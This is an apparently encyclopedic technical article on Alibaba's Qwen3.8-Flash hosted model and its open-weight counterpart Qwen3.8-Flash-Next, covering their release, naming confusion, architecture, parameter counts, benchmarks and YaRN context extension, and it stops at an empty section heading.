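# Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba's hosted model and its open-weight counterpart

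## What Alibaba released in August 2026

Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese internet and cloud-computing company Alibaba, announced two closely related large language models on 26 August 2026, Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Both take in text, images and video and produce text. Alibaba runs Qwen3.8-Flash, the hosted model, on its own servers and sells access to it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the downloadable model, comes as files that anyone can run on their own machines. It also previews the design Qwen plans to use in its next generation, Qwen4. Much of the early press coverage conflated the two models.

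Alibaba released the pair late in the month, after two other Qwen3.8 models. On 3 August Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, as a paid service and promised downloadable files the following week. According to Qwen's public log on the code-sharing site GitHub, those files came out on 12 August and a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 14 August. Both models are based on the design of Qwen3.5, released in February. The downloadable Flash model reworks that design, as the suffix "Next" hints. In September 2025 Qwen published Qwen3-Next, a preview of the layer design that Qwen3.5 brought into the main series five months later. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, likened the new model to Qwen3-Next in LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), with Qwen4 as the series it previews.

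### Weights, tokens and APIs

A language model is made up of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study it or train it further. The downloadable model has 125 billion weights in its main network, of which about 6 billion are used to compute any one piece of text, and another 51 billion in a separate lookup table. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, puts the total at 176 billion and notes that the headline figure of 125 billion excludes the table.

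According to LMSYS, the lookup table alone takes up about 95 gibibytes (102 gigabytes) at 16 bits per weight. Qwen also offers a version in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per weight. Using fewer bits per weight to save space is called quantization, and it can reduce the model's quality.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output. The downloadable model's native window, the length it handles without adjustment, is 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. The hosted model's default window is one million tokens. A large codebase that fits in the hosted model's window may therefore be too long for the downloadable model's, unless the user first extends that window.

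An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Customers of the hosted model use an API to send text to Alibaba's servers and get an answer back, without ever holding the weights. They need no special hardware, but they depend on Alibaba to keep the service running and unchanged. Someone who downloads the open-weight model can also put it behind an API, using a serving program such as SGLang, so the difference is who owns the server.

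A model is "open-weight" if its developer has published the weights for download. An open-source licence, in the strict sense, lets anyone use the work for any purpose, while plenty of open-weight models come with conditions. Many writers nevertheless use the two terms interchangeably. Qwen lists the downloadable model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under its own Qwen Community Licence, so "open-weight" is the safer term.

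### Why the download is not a base model

Developers train models like these in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. The resulting base model may respond to a question with more questions, since a document could plausibly continue that way. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason before answering and use tools.

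The downloadable model has been both pre-trained and post-trained. On the model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the files, Qwen describes the weights as "post-trained" and gives the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* reproduces the card. Consistent with this, the model by default writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a user can turn that off or choose among three levels of effort.

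Three uses of the word "base" may explain why Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is mistaken for a base model. Qwen describes the hosted model as "based on" it. Hugging Face also displays it as the "base model" on the pages of modified copies, such as Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, where the phrase means only the model that was modified. There is also a true base model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-Base, which is an earlier stage of the same model and has different weights from the ones on the download page. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen's technical report, tests it on fourteen benchmarks.

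A score for the base model cannot stand in for a score of the model that people download. During development, the team tried a variant whose attention layers received no information about the position of each token. It looked about as good as the normal version after pre-training, but after post-training it was much more likely to keep writing without ever stopping.

### The evening of 26 August

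Qwen gave advance notice of the download on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. By mid-afternoon Beijing time, the English-language outlet TechNode had reported the news in *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). Qwen planned to publish the standard and FP8 versions at 11 p.m. and said it was releasing them early so developers could prepare for the full Qwen4 family. It had not yet disclosed detailed specifications or performance figures.

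The announcement came before the scheduled hour. At 8:42 p.m., *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026), from the financial news outlet Yicai, reported the release, citing Qwen. It gave the model's size and context window and added that an API would open soon. The model would debut that night in QwenWork, Alibaba's AI assistant for office tasks. At 9:03 p.m., iFeng's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) reported that Alibaba had released the model and open-sourced it at the same time. The weights were not due for another two hours, so iFeng was probably describing the plan.

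Qwen published the weights on 26 August, though the exact time is uncertain. LMSYS announced the release in a post that day, saying it had happened "today", and released its own 4-bit version. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a blog post of the same date, the independent developer Willison (2026) described trying the model on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine from Nvidia. He used two heavily quantized copies from the company Unsloth, of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes, and prompted them to draw pelicans. Qwen's FP8 version has its own page on Hugging Face and the same licence as the standard version.

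The API's launch is harder to date. Qwen's announcement said it would come "soon", and Yicai repeated this at 8:42 p.m. At 9:03 p.m., iFeng reported, without giving a time, that developers and businesses could get the new model's API through Qwen's platform. Alibaba Cloud's product page, *qwen3.8-flash*, now lists the hosted model for sale in six regions, from Beijing to Virginia, but gives no launch date. If Yicai was right, the API opened that evening at the earliest, though it is unclear whether customers waited minutes or days.

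Qwen published the weights on the day of the announcement, but had only promised the API when the first reports appeared. With Qwen3.8-Max, three weeks earlier, it had launched the paid service first and released the weights nine days later.

### How the two models relate

On the model card, Qwen describes the hosted model as "the official version based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next" with "more production features". These include a default context length of one million tokens and official built-in tools, such as web search, that Alibaba runs on its own servers. The hosted model also comes with other Alibaba Cloud features, including context caching, which makes it cheaper to send the same text repeatedly. Qwen calls the downloadable model an "experimental preview" of the architecture that Qwen4 will use.

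The phrase "based on" describes the hosted model's origin, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba's servers run the same weights that Qwen published.

The hosted and downloadable models may well use the same weights. Qwen names two differences, the hosted model's built-in tools and its million-token context, and software around the model could account for both. Built-in tools run outside the weights, and a user of the downloadable model can already reach a million tokens with YaRN, a method of rescaling the model's position information that needs no new training. The sizes that Yicai reported for Qwen3.8-Flash also match the downloadable model's exactly. The interfaces are similar too. According to the model card, a developer who moves from a private copy to Alibaba's service changes the model's name and how the program passes a few settings.

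However, Alibaba Cloud says the hosted model "natively supports" a million tokens, whereas Qwen gives 262,144 as the native figure for the open-weight model. Taken literally, this would mean Alibaba had trained the hosted model further on very long texts, which would change its weights, but it may equally be loose product copy. Alibaba could also have quantized the hosted model or given it extra post-training without any outward sign. Customers see only the model's answers, so nobody outside the company can compare the two models' weights directly. The main text of *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* does not discuss the hosted model.

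The two models probably share an architecture and most or all of their training. Their weights could plausibly be identical, but this is unproven. Test results for the downloadable model are therefore good evidence about the hosted one, but they don't replace testing the hosted model itself. Alibaba can also update the hosted model, while the downloaded files don't change.

### One name for two models

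Qwen contributed to the confusion over names. In its announcement, the team described Qwen3.8-Flash as "now open-weight" and then promised a "production version", also called Qwen3.8-Flash, through the API. Read literally, this gives the downloadable weights and the hosted service the same name.

Some press reports also called the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash. Yicai used that name for a model with a native window of 262,144 tokens, which YaRN can extend to a million, and then reported that Qwen3.8-Flash would soon be available through an API. The window is in the open-weight model's specification, but the API is for the hosted model. iFeng used the shorter name throughout, even for the base model when comparing results before and after post-training. Pandaily used it in an English headline, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8-Flash with 6B Active Parameters at One-Ninth Training Cost*. TechNode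 and LMSYS used the full name, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Two other labels refer to the new design, not to separate products. The technical report's title uses "Qwen3.8-Next", without "Flash", for the architecture. On Hugging Face, the downloadable model is tagged "qwen4_exp", although its name places it in the 3.8 series.

These errors can mislead someone choosing between the models. A developer who relies on Yicai's figures could plan around a hosted context window about a quarter of its real size. A reader of Pandaily's headline could look for weights named Qwen3.8-Flash, but Qwen published them as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Claims that mention download sizes, the community licence or the figure of 262,144 tokens usually concern the downloadable model, while those that mention per-token prices or cloud regions in Alibaba's listings usually concern the hosted one.

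| | Hosted model (Qwen3.8-Flash) | Downloadable model (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's description | "Official version" | "Experimental preview" of the Qwen4 architecture |
| Access | API on Alibaba's servers | Files to run on one's own or rented machines |
| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens by default | 262,144 tokens natively, extensible to 1,000,000 |
| Tools | Built-in tools, with web search only in some regions | The user connects and runs the tools |
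| Further training | Alibaba offers no fine-tuning | Possible, because the user holds the weights |
| Terms | Alibaba's cloud service | Qwen Community Licence |
| Cost | A price per token | The user's own hardware and running costs |

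## The design the two models share

Alibaba hasn't published a separate technical description of the hosted model. All the known layer counts, formulas and test results come from the downloadable model, from its base version, or from smaller trial models that Qwen trained while working out the design. They probably hold for the hosted model too.

The model card, which Unsloth reproduces, lists 48 layers in 12 identical groups of four. Three layers in each group use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The fourth uses Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA), which draws directly on selected earlier tokens. Every layer ends with a mixture-of-experts block, which processes each token separately. Researchers who ran the weights also found 12 QSA layers among the 48, as reported in *GateSight* (2026), a paper on trimming the memory that models keep of earlier text.

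Much of this design predates Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba Cloud's post on the September 2025 preview, *Qwen3-Next*, already describes the same number of experts and the same ratio of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the team made the attention layers sparse, widened the channel that connects the layers, added a large lookup table and changed the training recipe.

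The program looks up each token in a table with one row of 2,560 numbers for each of the 248,320 vocabulary entries. In most language models, this list of numbers then passes through every layer, and each layer computes an update from the list and adds the update to it. Engineers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the program uses those scores to pick the next token.

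### Gated DeltaNet and its fixed-size memory

Standard attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with every stored key and takes a weighted average of the values. Every earlier token stays available, but the work per new token grows with the length of the text, so the total work grows with the square of the length.

A Gated DeltaNet layer replaces the growing store with a fixed one. Each of its 48 heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism, holds a matrix $S$ of 128 by 128 numbers. For token $t$ the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and then updates the matrix. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives the steps:

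$$\tilde S_{t-1} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}$$

$$e_t = v_t - \tilde S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t$$

$$S_t = \tilde S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t e_t^{\top}$$

$$y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, fades everything in the memory. The layer then retrieves the value that the faded memory holds under the key $k_t$, and $e_t$ is the difference between that value and the new one. A second number between 0 and 1, $\beta_t$, sets how much of this difference the layer writes back. The output $y_t$ is what the updated memory returns for the query. The layer computes both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token, so it can keep some material for a long time and drop other material quickly.

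The layer also scales each key to length 1, and it follows from the equations that

$$S_t^{\top} k_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\tilde S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t + \beta_t v_t .$$

With $\beta_t$ near 1, the new value almost entirely replaces the old one under the same key. Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 7. Simpler linear attention only adds to the memory, so it would return a blend of the two values, whereas this rule can return 7. Values under keys at right angles to $k_t$ change only through the fading.

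But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 keys at right angles to one another, so in a text of 100,000 tokens many keys overlap and each write disturbs other entries. That is a good reason to keep some layers that can access the original tokens.

Qwen tested the mixture on three trial models, each with 25 billion weights, 3 billion of them active (25B-A3B). One used full attention in all 28 layers. The other two used full attention in every fourth layer. For the remaining layers, one used Gated DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens. Qwen trained all three on 400 billion tokens of short text and 80 billion of longer text. Across nine benchmarks, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.81, the sliding-window hybrid 51.15 and the full-attention model 49.87.

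The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests, including by 7.8 points on a test of coding in several programming languages. It lost only on EvalPlus, which tests writing Python functions. This result is surprising because the hybrid discards information that full attention keeps. The sliding-window hybrid also beat full attention, which may mean that full attention needs more training than these models had to show its strengths. The team cautions that the results do not show which component caused each gain. Qwen3.5 already used the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, so the experiment supports an earlier design choice but does not explain how the new model improves on its predecessor.

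### Ten experts out of 512

After a layer has brought in information from earlier text, its mixture-of-experts block processes each token on its own. The block contains 512 small networks called experts. A router scores all of them for each token and sends the token through the ten highest-scoring ones. Every token also passes through one shared expert.

Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,560 by 640 numbers, or about 4.9 million weights. With 512 experts in each of 48 layers, the experts have 120.8 billion weights in total. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on a reasoning benchmark, derives the same figure from the model's configuration file. Experts therefore make up nearly all of the main network, and a token uses about 2% of the experts in each layer.

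The models have so many experts because adding experts increases capacity faster than it increases computation. Qwen3 models had 128 experts and used eight at a time. Qwen3-Next raised the total to 512. Alibaba Cloud reports that adding experts while keeping the number in use constant steadily reduced training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The saving is in computation, since the extra experts still take up memory.

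### The n-gram table at layer 2

An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens. At the second layer, the downloadable model looks up the 2-gram and the 3-gram that end at the current token in a very large table of learned numbers. The entry for "York" after "New" can differ from the entry for "York" after "of", so the model gets this distinction without using any layers to compute it.

A vocabulary of 248,320 entries has about 62 billion possible pairs, far too many for a table with a row for each. The model uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns each n-gram into a row number, so many n-grams share a row. LMSYS says the model limits the resulting confusion by applying eight separate hash functions to the 2-gram and eight to the 3-gram. Each function selects a row of 160 numbers, and the 16 rows together contain 2,560 numbers, which matches the width of the network. Two n-grams may share a row under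 one hash function, but they are very unlikely to do so under all eight.

Before adding the result to the token's stream, the model compares the retrieved numbers with the stream's current state and computes a gate from the comparison. The gate can shrink the contribution when the table entry doesn't suit the context. A short convolution then mixes in the results for the preceding tokens.

The row numbers depend only on the input tokens, so a server can work them out in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is running. The team put the table at layer 2 for this reason. In trials with the table at different depths, average scores ranged from 46.62 to 47.94, with layer 2 scoring highest. The average without a table was 45.44. Splitting the same number of weights between two depths brought no consistent benefit.

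Qwen also varied the table's size. Sizes here are multiples of the basic vocabulary of about 250,000 entries, and each average is the unweighted mean of the nine scores that *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports for that size.

| Table size | Training loss | Mean of nine benchmarks | MATH | C-Eval (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
| 20× | 1.553 | 53.3 | 37.4 | 71.8 |
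| 50× | 1.541 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 72.1 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 73.8 |
| 200× | 1.526 | 53.3 | 35.3 | 74.9 |

Loss kept falling as the n-gram table grew, but most of the benchmark gain came with the smallest table. With larger tables, only the Chinese test scores kept improving, and mathematics scores fell slightly. The model card lists 20 million n-gram entries for the released model, about 80 times the vocabulary, a size at which most benchmark scores had levelled off.

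These trials compare a model with a table to a smaller model without one. In another set, the team kept the total number of weights constant by removing experts to make room for the table. The loss improved slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197 at the best setting, but the benchmarks showed no clear improvement. For the same number of weights, the table therefore appears to be no better than more experts. Its advantage is that it needs almost no computation and can be stored in cheaper memory.

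### Qwen Sparse Attention

Every fourth layer uses QSA, which finds the relevant parts of the earlier text with a search that takes little compute, then runs normal attention on only those parts.

The search has its own small set of keys and queries. For each earlier token the layer computes a search key of 128 numbers, and it averages these keys in blocks of four consecutive tokens. Writing $\bar k_b$ for the averaged key of block $b$, after normalization and the addition of position information, and $q_t^h$ for the search query of token $t$ in head $h$, the score of a block is

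$$I_{t,b} = \sum_{h=1}^{4} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\langle q_t^h, \bar k_b \rangle\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A block counts only if all four of its tokens come no later than token $t$. The layer keeps the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens, and adds up to three tokens from the unfinished block at the end. Normal attention then runs over at most 2,051 positions, as LMSYS points out, and it uses the original keys and values. The averages serve only as an index.

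A text of 262,144 tokens has 65,536 blocks, and the layer keeps one in 128 of them. In a text of up to 2,048 tokens, it keeps every block, so QSA gives the same result as full attention with the same weights.

Qwen pre-trained the model with full attention and introduced QSA late, on sequences of 256,000 tokens. It first trained only the search component, for 1,000 steps and about 2 billion tokens, to predict where the existing attention layers put their weight. It then trained the whole network with sparse selection switched on, for 8,000 steps and roughly 200 billion tokens. In trials at a smaller scale (35B-A3B), switching to sparse attention straight after the first stage caused a clear drop in retrieval from long texts, which the second stage removed. By the end, the loss differed from that of a full-attention version by about 0.0001.

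On eight benchmarks of short tasks, the version with QSA averaged 76.8 and the full-attention version 75.9. QSA matched or beat full attention on seven and scored 0.7 points lower on the multilingual test MMMLU. The scores show that the conversion did no general damage. They are weaker evidence that the search finds the right passages, because many prompts in such tests are probably not much longer than 2,048 tokens, and for those the layer leaves out little or nothing. Tests on long texts are a better check of the search, and QSA also held up well against full attention on those.

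At one million tokens, Qwen measured the attention module as 7.6 times faster than standard attention when reading a prompt (prefill) and 4.9 times faster when generating text (decode). The advantage begins at about 64,000 tokens and increases from there. Both figures include the search, but they cover only the attention computation in 12 of the 48 layers. The Gated DeltaNet layers and the experts run no faster than before, so the model as a whole speeds up by less. If attention took up half the time needed to read a prompt, making it 7.6 times faster would make reading the prompt about 1.8 times faster.

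Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, because the search has to score every block, and a million tokens contain 250,000 blocks. SemiAnalysis writes that this computation stops growing once the text exceeds the 2,048-token budget, but that is true only of the final attention step. LMSYS notes that beyond a few thousand tokens the search determines how much computation the layer needs. A developer's analysis on the model's Hugging Face page, based on the configuration file, makes the same point and estimates that the data read per generated token rises with length, though about 85 times more slowly than in Qwen3.8-27B.

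Qwen chose blocks of four as a compromise. DeepSeek's earlier sparse attention scores every token individually, so searching long texts takes a lot of compute. Another known shortcut is to search in one attention layer and reuse the result in the next. In the 35B-A3B trials, averaging over blocks matched full attention and cut the search time to a quarter, while sharing results between layers only halved the time and still did worse than full attention. Qwen's explanation is that three Gated DeltaNet layers separate each attention layer from the next, so the two tend to need different parts of the text.

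### Four residual streams

The downloadable model keeps four parallel residual streams, $R_1$ to $R_4$, each with 2,560 numbers. Qwen calls its method of reading from and writing to them Gated Residual. With a single stream, the outputs of all 48 layers would be added into one sum, making an early layer's contribution hard to pick out later.

Before each attention, Gated DeltaNet or expert block, the model normalizes the four streams to $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_4$ and computes from them a gate $G_i$ for each stream, with a separate value between 0 and 1 for each of the 2,560 positions. The block's input is the gated average

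$$x = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} G_i \odot \hat R_i ,$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication position by position. The block turns $x$ into an output $y$, and the model adds this to every stream with a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 2:

$$R_i' = R_i + s_i\, y .$$

Reading is therefore controlled more finely than writing, which uses just one number per stream. Qwen tried finer control over writing but gained almost nothing. The gates for each read use two matrices of 10,240 by 320 weights. With two reads per layer, they total about 0.63 billion weights across all layers, roughly a tenth of those active for each token.

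The team compared four designs on 25B-A3B models trained on 560 billion tokens. The middle two follow mHC, an earlier method with several streams.

| Residual design | Training loss | Mean of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| Four streams, fixed mixing weights | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| Four streams, mixing weights computed from the data | 1.594 | 54.47 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.66 |

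Almost all the improvement comes from having four streams and letting the mixing depend on the data. Switching from mHC to Gated Residual adds 0.19 points, which is too small to mean much, and Qwen describes the two as comparable. Qwen chose Gated Residual because it omits a step that mixes the streams with one another, which reduces the data moved through memory.

Because the streams don't mix, the team could trace where each layer's output goes. In a 20-layer trial model, one stream carried output from the first layer far into the network, while the other three carried output between nearby layers. The first layer's Gated DeltaNet output made up 13.8% of what the attention block in layer 15 (counting from zero) received, compared with 2.0% in a matching single-stream model. Four other trained models with Gated Residual also had exactly one long-range stream.

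The gates also make training more stable. Qwen ran stress tests with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, set to several times its best value. In one test, adding a similar gate and changing nothing else cut sudden jumps in the loss from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. The team says the full-scale training run had no such jumps.

To save memory traffic, the designers tried restricting each block to the two streams with the strongest gates. Loss and benchmarks hardly changed during pre-training, but quality fell clearly after post-training, so they dropped the idea.

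### Drafting several tokens ahead

A language model normally needs a full pass through its layers for every token it generates. Much of the time in each pass goes into moving data from memory, so checking several tokens in one pass takes much less time than generating them one by one. Multi-token prediction takes advantage of this. The downloadable model has one additional layer, with 512 experts of its own, that quickly drafts the next few tokens. The main network then checks the draft in a single pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. If the check is exact, drafting affects the speed but not the quality of the text.

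In a preliminary test with reasoning turned off, SemiAnalysis measured an average of 3.24 tokens per pass when three tokens were drafted. The maximum is four, because the main network always produces one token itself. LMSYS reports 3.3 in its own tests.

The drafting layer also uses QSA. A new search for each drafted token would use up some of the time saved, so the model searches once and reuses the selected blocks for the whole draft. In Qwen's tests with four drafting steps, the average yield was 4.07 tokens with QSA and reuse, and 4.06 with full attention.

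### Counting the parameters

The main network and the n-gram table together have 176 billion weights, and the drafting layer adds 4 billion, for a total of 180 billion. NVIDIA's page for its compressed version, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4* (2026), gives the same figures for all three parts.

| Part | Weights stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | 125 billion | about 6 billion |
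| of which experts | 121 billion | 2.6 billion |
| N-gram table | 51 billion | 16 rows, or 2,560 numbers |
| Drafting layer | 4 billion | only when drafting |

The table has 20 million entries of 2,560 numbers each, or 51.2 billion numbers in total. Each of the 48 layers activates 11 experts of 4.9 million weights, which gives 2.6 billion active expert weights. The remaining 3.4 billion or so of the 6 billion active weights are in the parts that every token passes through, mainly the Gated DeltaNet and attention layers and the residual gates.

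The figure of 6 billion is a fair guide to how much arithmetic the model does on short texts. It understates the memory required, because a server needs access to all the experts. It also leaves out the arithmetic needed to compare tokens in attention, which uses no additional weights and grows with the length of the text.

### One ninth of the training cost

Qwen says that the base model took roughly a ninth of the training computation of Qwen3.7-Plus, a model with 397 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of active weights times the number of training tokens. The new model has 6/17 as many active weights, and according to Qwen it trained on about a third as many tokens:

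$$\frac{6}{17} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.12 .$$

This is closer to one part in eight and a half, but the claim is consistent because "a third" is itself a round number. Outsiders can't fully check it because Qwen has published the number of active weights for both models but not how many tokens either one trained on, and NVIDIA lists the size of the training data as undisclosed.

The one-ninth estimate counts arithmetic operations, not money, though Pandaily's headline about "training cost" might suggest otherwise. It doesn't account for how efficiently the chips ran, and four residual streams mean more data to move for each operation. It covers only the pre-training of one model, leaving out post-training and all the trial models that led to the design.

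It is harder to say how much of the saving comes from the architecture. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* provides its most direct evidence by comparing the first 276 billion tokens of three large training runs. All three used the same data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Adding Gated Residual to the Qwen3.5 design lowered the loss by 0.026, and the complete new design, with the n-gram table and a refined version of the gates, lowered it by a further 0.032. QSA did not contribute to these reductions because Qwen added it later.

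The training settings also contributed. Qwen switched most of the network to Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and recalculated the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step). On a trial model with 156 billion weights and 419 billion training tokens, the new settings gave an average score of 60.55, against 56.41 with the Qwen3.5 settings and the same amount of computation. Better training data might also explain part of the reduction in tokens, but the team reports no experiment that separates the effect of the data from that of the design.

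Qwen compared the base versions of both models on 14 benchmarks. The new, cheaper model leads on eight and trails by at most 2.6 points on the other six.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-Base | Qwen3.7-Plus-Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Redux | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.23 | 70.90 | +2.33 |
| SuperGPQA | 51.36 | 48.42 | +2.94 |
| BBH | 90.87 | 89.41 | +1.46 |
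| GPQA | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K | 93.29 | 92.95 | +0.34 |
| MATH | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 |
| EvalPlus | 78.76 | 78.06 | +0.70 |
| MultiPL-E | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain | 50.99 | 49.24 | +1.75 |
| MGSM | 89.33 | 85.42 | +3.91 |
| MMMLU | 84.86 | 84.53 | +0.33 |
| INCLUDE | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 |

The new model scores higher on eight of 14 benchmarks and leads by 0.6 points on average. Four of the differences are smaller than half a point, and Qwen gives no margins of error, so "about equal" is a better description of the results. The new model's largest lead is on MGSM, which tests grade-school mathematics in several languages, and its largest deficit is on MultiPL-E, which tests coding in several programming languages. SWEBench-Pretrain measures how closely the model's code changes resemble the correct ones, so a high score doesn't show that the changes work.

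Qwen ran all of these tests itself and compared the model only with earlier Qwen models. The other comparison is with Qwen3.8-27B-Base, which uses all of its 27 billion weights for every token. The new model scores higher on all 14 benchmarks while using less than a quarter as many weights per token, though it has more than six times as many to store.

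## Context length, from 262,144 tokens to one million

The downloadable model handles 262,144 tokens by default, and up to 1,000,000 if the user turns on YaRN. The hosted model handles 1,000,000 by default. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words.

Alibaba Cloud also limits each part of a request to the hosted model. The limits depend on whether the customer turns on thinking (written reasoning before the answer).

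| Hosted model, in tokens | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 991,808 | 983,616 |
| Longest reasoning | none | 262,144 |
| Longest answer | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Whole window | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A single request cannot reach all of these limits because the input, reasoning and answer share one window. The longest input leaves 8,192 tokens for the answer with thinking off, or 16,384 for the reasoning and answer together with thinking on. Leaving room for the longest reasoning and the longest answer limits the input to 606,784 tokens.

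On the model card, Qwen recommends the same limits for the downloadable model: 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final response. Together they total 393,216 tokens, one and a half times the native window, so they fit only with YaRN on. By default, the model keeps its reasoning from earlier turns, which fills the window faster in a long conversation.

Video can take up most of the native window too. For hour-long videos, Qwen suggests a setting that allows 224K video tokens. If K means 1,024 here, that leaves 32,768 tokens for the question, the reasoning and the answer.

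### How the model keeps track of position

The model's 12 attention layers use rotary position encoding to add information about the distance between tokens, which comparing queries with keys does not provide on its own. This method groups the numbers in a query or key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position.

Each attention head has 256 numbers per query or key, and the model rotates 64 of them, or 32 pairs. For every step forward in the text, pair $i$ turns by

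$$\theta_i = 10{,}000{,}000^{-2i/64} \text{ radians}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, 31.$$

When the model compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, the rotations affect the score only through the difference $(m-n)\,\theta_i$. Their effect therefore depends on the distance between the two tokens, regardless of where they are in the text.

The fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens, so it helps to distinguish neighbouring positions. The slowest would need about 38 million tokens for a full turn and gives only a rough sense of distance. (For images and video, the model divides the 32 pairs among time, height and width. In plain text all three positions are the same.)

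The longest training sequences Qwen describes had 256K tokens, the length of the native window. Over that distance, 22 of the 32 pairs complete at least one full turn, so training covered every angle they can take. The other ten complete less than one turn, so when two tokens are 600,000 positions apart, these pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. The model may then get the distance wrong or give the earlier token the wrong weight.

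The 36 Gated DeltaNet layers process tokens in order and have no rotary encoding, so YaRN doesn't change them.

### Stretching the range with YaRN

YaRN, a method that Bowen Peng and colleagues developed, slows down the pairs that would otherwise reach unfamiliar angles. Let $L$ be the native window, $s$ the factor by which the user wants to extend it, and $r_i = L\theta_i/2\pi$ the number of turns that pair $i$ makes within the native window. In its usual form, YaRN replaces each rotation speed with

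$$\theta_i' = (1-\gamma_i)\,\frac{\theta_i}{s} + \gamma_i\,\theta_i ,$$

$$\gamma_i = \begin{cases} 0 & r_i < 1 \\ (r_i-1)/31 & 1 \le r_i \le 32 \\ 1 & r_i > 32. \end{cases}$$

Qwen recommends a factor of 4, because 4 × 262,144 = 1,048,576, slightly more than a million. With these thresholds, the formula leaves the 15 fastest pairs unchanged, slows the ten slowest to a quarter of their speed, and slows the seven in between by smaller amounts. At a distance of 1,048,576 tokens, the ten slowest pairs then reach the same angles they used to reach at 262,144.

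Slowing all 32 pairs by a factor of four would also keep the angles in range, but it would make neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The fast pairs don't need slowing because they made many full rotations during training.

To turn on YaRN, a user edits the model's configuration file or passes the same settings to a serving program such as vLLM, SGLang or TokenSpeed at launch. The user must also raise the program's length limit. These changes leave the weights as they are but affect both QSA's search for relevant blocks and the attention that follows, because the search rotates half of its own 128 numbers in the same way.

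The second part of the original method multiplies attention scores by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, or about 1.30 for a factor of 4, which concentrates attention on the strongest matches. This may not suit Qwen's models. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026) extended the context of two Qwen3.5 models by a factor of 4 and got the best full-attention accuracy without it.

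### Why the setting can hurt short texts

The serving programs use static YaRN, in which the factor stays the same however long the text is. With a factor of 4, a gap of 10,000 tokens turns the slowest pairs by the angle that corresponded to 2,500 tokens in training, while the fast pairs behave as before. The model was never trained on that combination, and the mismatch affects even short prompts that fit in the native window.

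A program could in principle choose the factor to suit each text, but servers store the keys of earlier tokens after rotating them. If the factor changed as a conversation grew, the stored keys would have the wrong rotation and the server would have to recompute them.

Qwen warns on the card that static YaRN may reduce performance on shorter texts, but gives no measurement of the loss. It advises users to turn YaRN on only when needed, with the smallest factor that covers their texts. For typical lengths of about 524,288 tokens, it recommends a factor of 2, since that is twice 262,144. The slow pairs then run at half speed instead of a quarter, which is closer to what the model learned. An organisation with both short and very long inputs could run two servers, one with YaRN and one without, but would have to load the weights twice.

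### Memory for long texts

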